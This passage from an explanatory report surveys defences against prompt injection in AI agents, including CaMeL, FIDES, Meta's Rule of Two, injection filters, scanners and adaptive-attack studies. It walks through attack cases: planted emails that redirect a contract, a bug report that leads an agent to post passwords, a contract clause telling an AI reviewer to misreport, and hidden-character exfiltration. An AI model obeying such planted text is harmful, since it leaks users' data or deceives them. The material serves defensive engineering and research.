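The bug-fixing team does not fit neatly under any of the three barriers. It knew that an agent running commands was dangerous, had made an effort, and had controls. But it misjudged how well those controls would work when a stranger's text could influence the software's next action. Two products are a very small sample, but the mistakes were specific and the testers demonstrated their consequences.

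### What kind of knowledge is missing

The phrase "knowledge gap" suggests that security researchers have information that application engineers need. That describes many of the independent developers fairly well, since a short explanation of prompt injection could change how they design their next agent.

It describes the IBM developers less well, though their complaint about missing controls needs some qualification. Nobody has a mature method for making a model ignore hostile text, but there are mature methods for limiting the damage when it doesn't. Eykholt and colleagues recommend several that long predate language models, such as running the agent's commands in an isolated environment, blocking network connections it does not need and giving it few permissions. An engineer who looks for a defence in the model itself will find only immature options and may conclude that nothing works.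 Engineers also need to know where in the system to put a defence, which is harder to teach than the fact that an attack exists.

Still, some of the IBM developers were already limiting their agents' tools and data, and they objected that customers wanted the capabilities these limits removed. More teaching would not resolve that conflict. Resolving it requires either a design that preserves more of the agent's usefulness or a manager willing to sell a less capable product.

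Experience with language models may not fill the gap either. For *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people who write prompts as part of software. Even those who had written dozens of prompts, each with many revisions, struggled to reliably predict how a model would respond. The study was not about security, but developers who cannot predict how a model will treat ordinary input will probably do no better with input written to deceive it.

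Eykholt and colleagues conclude that agents now require more expertise than typical developers have, and that researchers should supply protection that doesn't depend on that expertise, such as a ready-made isolated environment that an engineer can add with a simple command. Several of Zhang and colleagues' participants asked for something similar. Google's safe database commands are a good precedent. But the IBM interviews suggest that developers won't use a ready-made control if it blocks something a client is paying for. To avoid that, its designers would need to learn from application engineers, who know best which tools an agent uses together, which actions its users cannot undo and how much delay those users will accept.

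## Research designs that limit the damage: from CaMeL to product code

The developers at IBM complained that they had few mature ways to control an agent, and that the ones they had made it less useful. Since 2023, some researchers have assumed that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and have designed the code around it to limit the damage. Their designs can block certain attacks no matter how an attacker words them. But the agent still loses some abilities, and engineers have to do a good deal of work before they can use one of these designs in a product.

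### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller passes material between them. A request to summarise the latest email would go like this:

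1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller fetches it, stores the text under the name `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
4. The controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

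A hostile email might contain a command to delete the user's mail, but the only model that reads it cannot delete anything. Willison allowed one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of answers, such as "urgent" and "not urgent", the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to be complicated to build and worse to use, and he worried that a single mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would waste all the other work.

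The quarantined model can still do some harm. Its output may include a false summary or instructions to paste private data into an attacker's website. If it processes a hostile message along with the user's other mail, its summary could leak private data through an image, as answers from ChatGPT and Bard did. Willison's rules therefore forbid links and images in such cases, so an engineer who adopts the pattern still has to control what the application displays.

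### The email assistant under CaMeL

The pattern also had a flaw that Willison had not noticed. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address. An attacker who can alter the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the controller will send the document there.

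Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, described this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first defence he had seen that claimed to provide strong guarantees. It works in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language.
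2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted content, the interpreter has a quarantined model extract it and stores the answer as a variable.
4. The interpreter tags each variable with where its value came from and who may read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against that tool's policy. The policies are also ordinary code, written as Python functions, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.

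CaMeL calls the tags capabilities, although they are labels on data rather than the keys that Hardy meant by the word. Following data through a program this way is called information-flow tracking, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s.

When a user asks the email assistant to summarise the morning's mail, the program fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarise them and displays the result. The program contains no code that searches the mailbox or sends anything, and a hostile email cannot add any, so the attack fails before the system checks any policy.

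Policies matter when the user does want to send something. For the request "Send Hansen Supplies the contract they asked for", the privileged model might write a program like this:

```
email = get_last_email(sender="Hansen Supplies")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Where should the contract go?", email)
contract = find_file("Hansen contract")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

Suppose an attacker has sent an email in the supplier's name, and the quarantined model returns the attacker's address. The tag on `address` shows that it came from an email. The policy for `send_email` accepts only trusted recipients, so the interpreter blocks the outgoing email or asks the user to approve it. The contract would have gone to the attacker under Willison's two-model pattern.

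But the policy also blocks a genuine supplier's request to send the contract to a new accounts department. The interpreter cannot distinguish the two cases, so the user has to decide. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that asking too often wears users out.

A request like "Go through my inbox and deal with anything urgent" is harder still, because the right actions depend on emails that the privileged model is not allowed to read. The model would have to plan for every kind of urgent email in advance.

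CaMeL also does not ensure that the information it handles is true. A plan with all the right steps can still produce a report with the wrong figures, as in Måløy's attack on Word.

FIDES, a related design from Microsoft researchers (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), also labels data and checks the labels before each action. But its planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing a complete program first, and it normally receives a placeholder in place of an untrusted result.

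### What the tests found

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a bank and a travel agency. It also includes 35 goals that an attacker might pursue by planting text in the tools' output.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces earlier results for CaMeL with two models. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran the code that CaMeL's authors released, and *Kairos* (2026) tested CaMeL with its policies switched on.

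| Test | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier results, OpenAI's o4-mini-high | 62.5% to 81.4%, depending on the setting | 1 of 963 |
| Earlier results, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4% to 53.8%, depending on the setting | 0 of 963 |
| *SecureClaw*, during attacks | 195 of 629 (31%) | 0 of 629 |
| *Kairos*, three models, during attacks | 26% to 41% | 0% to 0.4% |

The security results are consistently excellent, but the share of tasks completed varies widely. This is partly because of the model, since a weak planner writes programs that don't work, and partly because of the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with its policy checks switched on. Results obtained without policies therefore overstate how many tasks a fully protected system would complete, because they leave out the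 check that would have kept the contract from going to the wrong address.

*SecureClaw* and *Kairos* both present rival designs, so their tests may not show CaMeL at its best. Still, *Kairos* usefully compares CaMeL with Progent, which restricts how an agent may use each tool. With the same three models, Progent completed 58%, 70% and 32% of tasks during attacks, but between 5% and 12% of the attacks succeeded. Some companies would choose Progent for a travel assistant and CaMeL for a bank.

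CaMeL does worse on tasks that cannot be planned in advance. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) tested CaMeL on three newer sets of tasks involving GitHub, daily life and shopping. CaMeL completed none of the tasks because its planner could not produce complete plans for them.

CaMeL lowers task success less when the model is more capable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on 112 industrial tasks that required several agents to work together. The success rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. Models that plan better can anticipate more possibilities, but a loss of 13 points would still be hard to accept in many products.

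The researchers also extended AgentDojo to groups of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. But GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune, since attackers in a large public contest had some success against every leading model they tried.

CaMeL is awkward for an engineer to justify to a manager because, with a strong model, a standard test may show its drawbacks and no benefit. The benefit is protection against new attacks, which the test does not include.

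Standard tests can also understate the drawbacks of isolation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, point out that most of these tests use tasks that the user's request describes in full. Real agents often have to read something, such as a configuration file, to find out what to do next. The researchers built a test around tasks that require this kind of reading and tried eight defences on it. None combined strong protection, usefulness and speed.

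### Six patterns for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with current models. They suggest building agents for particular jobs, so that untrusted input cannot trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They describe six ways to do this.

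| Pattern | How it works | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any action the engineer did not foresee |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted content | The ability to change course |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that need free text, or one model to read several documents together |
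| Dual LLM | Willison's two-model pattern | The planner's ability to reason about what the content says |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Tasks that the model cannot plan in advance |
| Context-minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers tailored to the user's exact wording |

A simple agent may need only a simple pattern. A customer service chatbot that can send a link to the latest order or open the password settings could use the action-selector pattern, which is slightly more complicated than an ordinary menu. An agent that looks for this month's invoices among a user's files could use the map-reduce pattern, with a separate model answering yes or no for each file. A malicious instruction in one file could then cause that file to be wrongly counted as an invoice, but could not affect the results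 for the others.

The weaker patterns leave gaps that an engineer might miss. Under plan-then-execute, an agent that tidies files might commit to using only a find command and a move command. Both look harmless, but hostile text could still get the agent to find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that planning first would do little to limit what the assistant can do, because strangers' emails should rarely determine which actions it takes. Their view is more optimistic than the test results, perhaps because they had in mind an assistant with a few well-defined jobs. They also note that a hostile email could make the assistant hide private information in its reply using invisible characters, which even a careful user who checked the reply before sending it might not notice.

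### Rules an engineer can remember

Willison's warning about the "lethal trifecta" is simpler to apply than any of these patterns. An engineer checks whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If it does, removing any one of the three prevents theft of the private data.

But the trifecta covers only theft. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files is dangerous even if it can't send anything out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, goes further. As Willison noted at the time, it draws on both the trifecta and a rule from Google's Chrome team. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

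- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs to process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally should have a person supervising it. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher's annotated copy of Meta's post, includes Meta's example of a web research agent. The agent has to read unfamiliar pages and fill in forms, so Meta limits its access to private data by running the browser in isolation, without the user's logged-in accounts. The annotator also liked Meta's suggestion that an agent could still communicate externally if it never visited URLs it had constructed itself.

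Meta's rule is only a rough guide. An agent with no private data could still read a hostile page and then post abuse in a company's name. An engineer has to consider what an agent could do under each combination the rule allows, and may not have time for that in a design meeting.

It is harder to write code for the rule David C passed on, which is to drop a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The closest match is in Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes labels that list who may read each piece of data. In its example, Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains sales figures that only she and Alex may see. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex is on both lists of readers, so the agent cannot reply to Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya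 had copied Marco in on her email, the agent could have replied automatically.

These lists control only who can learn something. David C's rule would also limit what a message can make the agent do, which Microsoft handles with a second label that marks data as trusted or untrusted.

### The work between a prototype and a product

Someone has to write the policies these designs rely on. To add tools from a new supplier to Microsoft's experimental gateway, an engineer has to, for each tool, describe the format of its results, write a function that works out their labels, and write or choose a policy. As a shortcut, Microsoft suggests inferring cautious labels and rules from descriptions that some tools already have, such as whether they only read data.

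Whoever writes the policy needs to know both what the product is for and how someone might attack it. Users would find this even harder. Willison wrote that the idea of having them write policies made him "deeply nervous", because after two decades in application security he still hadn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permission system.

CaMeL also needs better documentation than most tools have. Its planner writes code to process a tool's results before receiving any, so the documentation must specify their format. AgentDojo's tool descriptions do not include this, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it for every tool. They consider this a modest, one-time task.

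Running costs rise too. Wang and colleagues found that defences that control an agent's actions could cost up to three times as much as running the agent unprotected. But extracting an address is easier than planning, so CaMeL's quarantined model can be small and cheap. It might even run on the user's device, in which case the company that supplies the larger model would never see the user's email.

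Labels also accumulate during a session. In Microsoft's version, one hostile bug report makes everything that follows count as untrusted, unless the engineer explicitly removes it. An assistant that runs all day would soon read something from a stranger and then need approval for many of its useful actions. Microsoft argues that information-flow tracking should reduce approvals overall, because the user has to step in only when an action poses a real risk, but that depends on how precise the labels are.

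A system of several protected agents may still be vulnerable. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave one agent a database of job applicants, another the ability to send messages, and a third the job of coordinating them. All three used CaMeL without policies. The user asked the system to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database, and the coordinating agent included it in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

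The researchers fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, after which no attack in their tests succeeded. But an engineer who connected three products, each correctly described as protected by CaMeL, would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write long programs to cover whatever might appear on the screen. The programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, and the researchers say this took as much engineering as building earlier computer-use agents.

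Those agents could not use CaMeL's policies effectively either. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but "click here" could mean almost anything. The researchers showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead an agent to an attacker's website, because the plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices.

The tracking can have gaps. Garby and colleagues showed that a program can mark a customer as rich at the start and change the mark only if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that changes the mark never runs, so CaMeL does not record that the mark depends on the balance, and the program can reveal the mark to an outsider. An attacker would struggle to exploit this, because CaMeL's planner writes its programs without seeing the attacker's text. But even specialists can easily miss a way for data to leak, which is a good reason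 for engineers not to write their own tracking code.

### Who had shipped such a design by late 2026

Microsoft has gone furthest in giving application engineers something they can install. In May 2026 it added FIDES to Agent Framework, its library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project. One report contains a hidden request to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment.

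1. The agent reads the report, which the framework labels as untrusted.
2. The attack fools the model, which asks to read the password file. The framework allows this and labels the contents as private.
3. The model asks to post a comment. The policy for that tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

The passwords stay private even though the model did everything the attacker wanted. The engineer has to label data sources, state what each sensitive tool accepts and add a few lines of configuration, but does not have to write tracking code. This is close to the ready-made protection that Eykholt and colleagues recommended.

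However, FIDES is experimental, and engineers have to turn it on. If they forget to label a tool, the framework treats that tool's results as trusted and public. An engineer who does not realise that bug reports can carry an attack may therefore install FIDES and get little protection. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be a secure default, but it would probably block many harmless actions until engineers had labelled their tools.

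Microsoft also worked with GitHub, which it owns, to add information-flow tracking to GitHub's command-line coding assistant and to the server that connects agents to GitHub. Both features are off by default, and the assistant's version covers only some of GitHub's own tools.

Google has used some of the ideas in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that reviews each action the browser's agent proposes. The design is partly inspired by CaMeL and Willison's two-model pattern. The reviewer sees a description of the action but not the web page, so an attacker cannot give it instructions directly. Google Cloud describes the reviewer as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

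Unlike CaMeL's planner, Chrome's planner reads untrusted pages, and the reviewer is a model that can make mistakes. Google keeps more of the agent's flexibility but gives up CaMeL's guarantee. It adds some deterministic safeguards, such as limiting model-generated URLs to known public ones, and asks the user before the agent opens a banking site or signs in with a saved password. The full design has separate lists of sites the agent may only read and sites where it may also click and type, but Parker's team simplified the first release by not separating them.

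Smaller companies have also adopted the ideas. Archestra, a start-up, says in its promotional material that it built the two-model pattern into its product after trying other approaches.

### The people behind the designs

In this line of work, security researchers and the people who build products overlap. Willison is a programmer. Most of CaMeL's ten authors worked at Google, including Kern, who described how the company made its database commands safe by default. Another CaMeL author, Ilia Shumailov, had left Google DeepMind by October 2025 to run a company that builds security tools for agents, according to the announcement for his talk *Is it even possible to defend AI agents against attacks in practice?* (2025). The study on computer-using agents lists that company as the employer of three of its authors.

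The six patterns came from a similarly mixed group of academics and employees of IBM, Google, the telecoms company Swisscom and the security start-up Invariant Labs. One member, Kathrin Grosse, had earlier interviewed practitioners about attacks on machine learning. At Microsoft, a software engineer on Agent Framework and a researcher who had helped invent FIDES wrote the announcement together.

Several of these teams have also released code that lets other researchers repeat their experiments, but a company needs a maintained library that supports its existing tools and handles approvals. Microsoft's researchers had product engineers to work with and still took a year to get from their paper to an experimental feature. An engineer at a company without such researchers would have to do much of that work alone, or wait for a framework to supply it.

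## Filters and test tools for application teams

Engineers who cannot rebuild an agent around a design like CaMeL can still add a filter or run a scanner. Both package researchers' knowledge as software that engineers can install. A filter tries to recognise malicious text in live requests. A scanner runs known attacks against an application before release and reports which ones worked.

### What a filter does and what it leaves to the engineer

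Most filters are small models that their makers have trained on examples of attacks and of harmless text. In the email assistant, a filter would work like this:

1. The application fetches an email and passes the text to the filter before the main model sees it.
2. The filter returns a score between 0 and 1 for how much the text looks like an injection.
3. The application compares the score with a threshold, often 0.5.
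4. If the score is below the threshold, the email goes to the main model. If it is above, the application drops the email or stops and asks a person.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls filters the easiest defence to adopt, because they need no change to the agent or its model. But the engineer still has to choose the filter, the text it checks, the threshold and what happens to flagged text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more legitimate work. In one of Liu's examples, a banking agent changes a user's password and the tool replies "Password updated." The filter PIGuard gave this harmless message a score of 1.00, so an application that dropped flagged text would have failed the task with no attacker involved.

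Published scores are a poor guide to choosing a filter. Liu tested fifteen filters on tool outputs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks, and on BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code. The first three columns below show the share of attacks each filter caught when Liu set it to wrongly flag 1% of harmless text. The last column shows how many AgentDojo tasks each filter's false alarms would have stopped at the default threshold.

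| Filter | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard scored high on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs had trained on text that looked like an agent's inputs. Liu concludes that a filter works on text that resembles its training data, and advises teams to test filters on their own agent's tool outputs.

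An application engineer can measure a filter's false alarm rate without knowing anything about attacks, using only a sample of the application's ordinary traffic. False alarm rates were fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks. Measuring how many attacks a filter catches is harder, because someone has to supply realistic attacks.

Filters work worst on text that is naturally full of instructions. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested eleven filters on 683 commercial contracts from their employer, the contract-review firm Ivo AI, and 510 public ones. The other side in a deal writes the contract and could add a clause telling any AI reviewer to report that the contract contains no service guarantees. At default settings, one filter flagged 92% of the firm's untampered contracts, and two flagged every public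 one. Others flagged almost no contracts, even those containing attacks. No filter both raised fewer false alarms and caught more attacks than a list of five simple text patterns.

A general-purpose model with a carefully written prompt did much better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 raised no false alarms on the contracts and always scored a tampered contract as more suspicious than the original. When a cheaper model read everything and Opus checked only what that model flagged, the results were nearly the same at less than a sixth of the cost. But nobody adapted the attacks to these models, which also have to read the attacker's text.

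Heimann and colleagues recommend that a filter alert a lawyer rather than block the review, but warn that people learn to ignore the alerts when false alarms are frequent. The engineer therefore needs to know how many alerts the lawyers can check.

One likely reason for the false alarms is that the attacks in training data look alike. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested models trained to resist injection by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model refused the second question 4% of the time before the training and 90% of the time after one kind of training, apparently because it had learned that attacks come near the end of a prompt.

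### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Liu and Heimann and colleagues used fixed attacks rather than adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. Ten of the defences dealt mainly with prompt injection and two with jailbreaks. The fourteen researchers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

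The original evaluations had mostly used a fixed list of known attacks or a general attack program not adjusted to the defence. Most reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which a program with plenty of computing power proposed an attack, measured how close it came to succeeding, and kept and revised the best attempts. They also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences by hand.

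Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences. They succeeded at least 95% of the time against defences that added instructions to the prompt, and at least 96% against those that trained the model on known attacks. One of these trained models, MetaSecAlign, had let through only 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. In the contest, each challenge was beaten by at least one person.

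These are the results for the four filters with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The fourth column is the median number of attempts the program needed when it succeeded.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Attempts needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
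| Model Armor, from Google | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed about half as many ordinary tasks with it. This is consistent with the false alarms Liu later measured. PromptGuard barely reduced the agent's usefulness but gave little protection.

The results for a stronger model are more worrying for anyone who relies on fixed tests. With no defence, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack, but the adaptive program succeeded in 75% of cases. An engineer who ran only the fixed attacks would have had no reason to add protection.

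These tests gave the attacking program an important advantage by providing the filter's score and verdict after each attempt. A stranger sending emails would not normally see either. Nasr and colleagues were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, so their percentages do not predict how often criminals will succeed. They also left out designs that plan before reading untrusted content, because most of their attacks could not have worked against those.

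### If a filter stops 99 attempts in 100

Willison's view that a defence which stops 99 attacks in 100 has failed can be put into numbers. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another. The chance that the filter stops all of the first 100 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

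```
chance that all 100 fail      = 0.99^100     = 0.37
chance that at least one passes = 1 - 0.37   = 0.63
```

The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of getting at least one message through. The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and exceeds 99% after 500, and sending 500 emails costs very little.

False alarms also add up when a filter checks a document in pieces. Heimann and colleagues had to split contracts into pieces short enough for the filters, with a median of 13 pieces per contract. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of pieces, it will flag about 12% of harmless 13-piece contracts.

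Real attempts are not independent, however. Sending the same email 100 times helps very little, because the filter will usually give it the same score each time. An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to work. Some targets are also harder than others. Against PIGuard, half of the program's successes with Gemini came within 46 attempts. If all attempts on all targets had been equally likely to succeed, almost no target would have survived 800 attempts, but 29% did.

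The 1% is also uncertain, since it usually comes from a benchmark of old attacks. An attack that gets past the filter succeeds only if the main model follows the hostile text and the application lets the model do something harmful. The calculation is better for showing why a small failure rate gives little comfort when attackers can keep trying than for estimating the risk to a particular product.

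### Checking what comes out

Checking what an application is about to send out can be easier than filtering incoming text, because an input filter has to recognise every way of phrasing an attack. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared nine setups of a chatbot, including one with no defence. The chatbot's system prompt contained three secrets, such as a database access code. An attack program posed as a user and tried to extract the secrets, making ten attempts a round for up to 500 rounds.

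A filter on incoming text failed after 39 rounds, and security rules in the system prompt failed after 49. Telling the model to rank the system prompt above the user lasted 247 rounds, and stating the rules both before and after the user's text lasted 277. Only the two setups that checked the chatbot's replies did not fail, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The check was a few lines of ordinary code that blocked any reply containing part of the system prompt.

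Six of the paper's seven authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product. A bigger problem is that the researchers detected leaks the same way the defence did, by looking for exact strings. If the model had reworded or encoded a secret, the defence would have let the reply through and the researchers would have counted no leak. They acknowledge this, but the perfect score was partly a result of how they measured leaks.

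Their general advice, to enforce limits in code that the model cannot influence, still agrees with the research on design-level defences. An exact check is more reliable for the email assistant than it was for the chatbot. An attacker can decode an encoded secret but can't receive mail sent to a paraphrase of an address, so code that compares each recipient with an approved list misses much less. For the chatbot, Deep and colleagues recommend keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether, which requires no filter.

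The experiment also shows that a team testing for only an afternoon could easily miss a serious leak. Most of the setups that later failed had leaked only fragments after 25 rounds. Their scores then stayed near zero for a long time, until they leaked almost everything in a single round.

### The case for a filter as one layer

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters a useful but limited part of a defence, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Many real attackers are unsophisticated, like the phishers that Apruzzese and colleagues studied. An attacker who sends one standard message to thousands of companies will not make 46 attempts against each.

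Layers can also limit damage when none is reliable alone. When Deep and colleagues combined all their defences except the check on replies, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak was minor. A team can also learn from a filter's records that someone is trying to attack its product.

The risk is that a team will give the agent more access because it has a filter. Before launch, the team could ask whether it would accept the agent's permissions with the filter switched off. If an injected email could then empty the customer's bank account, the permissions are too broad, since the filter will sometimes miss an attack. If the worst outcome is a misleading summary, a filter that makes this less frequent may be all the product needs, as long as its false alarms do not drive users away.

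### How scanners work

Three widely known scanners came from people in quite different jobs. Leon Derczynski, a professor at the IT University of Copenhagen, developed one of them, garak, in 2023, and the chipmaker Nvidia now maintains it. It copies the approach of Nmap, a program that security staff use to find the computers and services on a network. Its "probes" send prompts to a system, and its "detectors" examine the replies for signs that an attack worked. The knowledge gap evidently affects security staff too. *garak* (2024) notes that many security teams lack experience of building and testing AI systems, so the tool has to serve people who know security but are new to language models.

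PyRIT came from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. According to *PyRIT* (2024), the team had used the tool in more than 100 operations, including tests of Microsoft's Copilot assistants. It is a set of parts that a specialist can use to build a test, so it requires more of its user than a ready-made scan.

Promptfoo is the clearest exception to the idea that security knowledge comes from outside product teams. Ian Webster led the engineers building language-model features at Discord, a chat service with 200 million users, and found that existing security scanners could not test for prompt injection. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that he wrote Promptfoo on nights and weekends. The tool sends the finished application the kinds of messages a user or attacker would, records any attack that succeeds,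 and uses the result to refine the next one.

Deciding what a scanner should test is harder than running it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's team, advises choosing attacks based on what a system can do and where people use it. For the email assistant, the engineer would have to connect the scanner to the whole application, because testing the model alone would leave out the mail tools. The scanner should deliver the attack text in an email, as a stranger would, because typing it into the chat box tests what a hostile user can do instead.

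The engineer also has to define what counts as a failure. A detector that looks for forbidden words in the reply would miss an assistant that writes an acceptable summary but forwards a contract without telling the user, so the test needs to inspect outgoing mail. A model may also respond differently to the same input, so passing a test once proves little. Microsoft's team uses automation partly to repeat tests and estimate how often a failure occurs. An engineer then has to decide what failure rate should stop a release, and rerun the tests when the model or the tools change.

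### When more attacks add little

Vendors advertise how many attacks their tools contain, but a large collection may hold many versions of the same attack. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PIPETTE* using two programs that invent attacks, PISmith and RL-Hammer. They ran both against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks, then trained a separate copy of the model on each program's successful attacks.

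The copy trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the copy trained on RL-Hammer's, even though PISmith broke more of the tasks (69% versus 33%) and collected more successful attacks (7,132 versus 4,282). The researchers tried three new attacks on each copy, and the most effective one succeeded in 47.5% of cases against the PISmith copy and 27.5% against the RL-Hammer copy.

He and colleagues think both programs found a few strategies that worked and kept rewording them. The programs got rewards for variety, but these measured differences in wording, so a program could earn them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. When the researchers sorted the attacks by strategy, they found the collections had stopped gaining many new strategies early on.

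The evidence is suggestive but thin. The larger collection gave the worse result in three of four comparisons, but each used only 40 test tasks. The main result was 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and the other three comparisons differed by only one or two tasks. Zorz (2026) adds in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, which makes the test unusually hard. The study also does not show that training on many attacks is worse than no training, since it compared the two trained copies with each other.

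Even so, an engineer choosing a scanner has good reason to ask how many attack strategies it tries and how often its makers add new ones. The program built by He and colleagues is rewarded for finding new strategies. Agents trained with its attacks and a new training method were much more resistant, and adaptive attacks against them succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 tasks.

### Whether tools teach or replace understanding

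An engineer can install a filter without learning why a model follows instructions in an email, much as Google's engineers can use its safe database commands without studying the flaw they prevent. Those commands block the flaw by design, but a filter misses some attacks and blocks some harmless text. Someone on the team has to understand both kinds of mistake to set the filter's threshold and decide what else the application needs.

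Scanners have more potential to teach. An engineer who sees a test email make their own assistant forward a contract learns something a general warning may not convey, and the record of the attack shows which tool forwarded it. But a scanner can also reduce security to a score on a dashboard. The studies of these tools measure attacks and false alarms, not what engineers learned, so any teaching effect is still a guess.

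There is better evidence for the danger of false confidence. A passed scan means that one set of attacks failed against one version of the application. GPT-5 Mini passed such a test and then failed against adaptive attacks. Deep and colleagues' setups looked much safer after 25 rounds than after 300. Nasr and colleagues warn that success on fixed tests gives "only a false sense of security".

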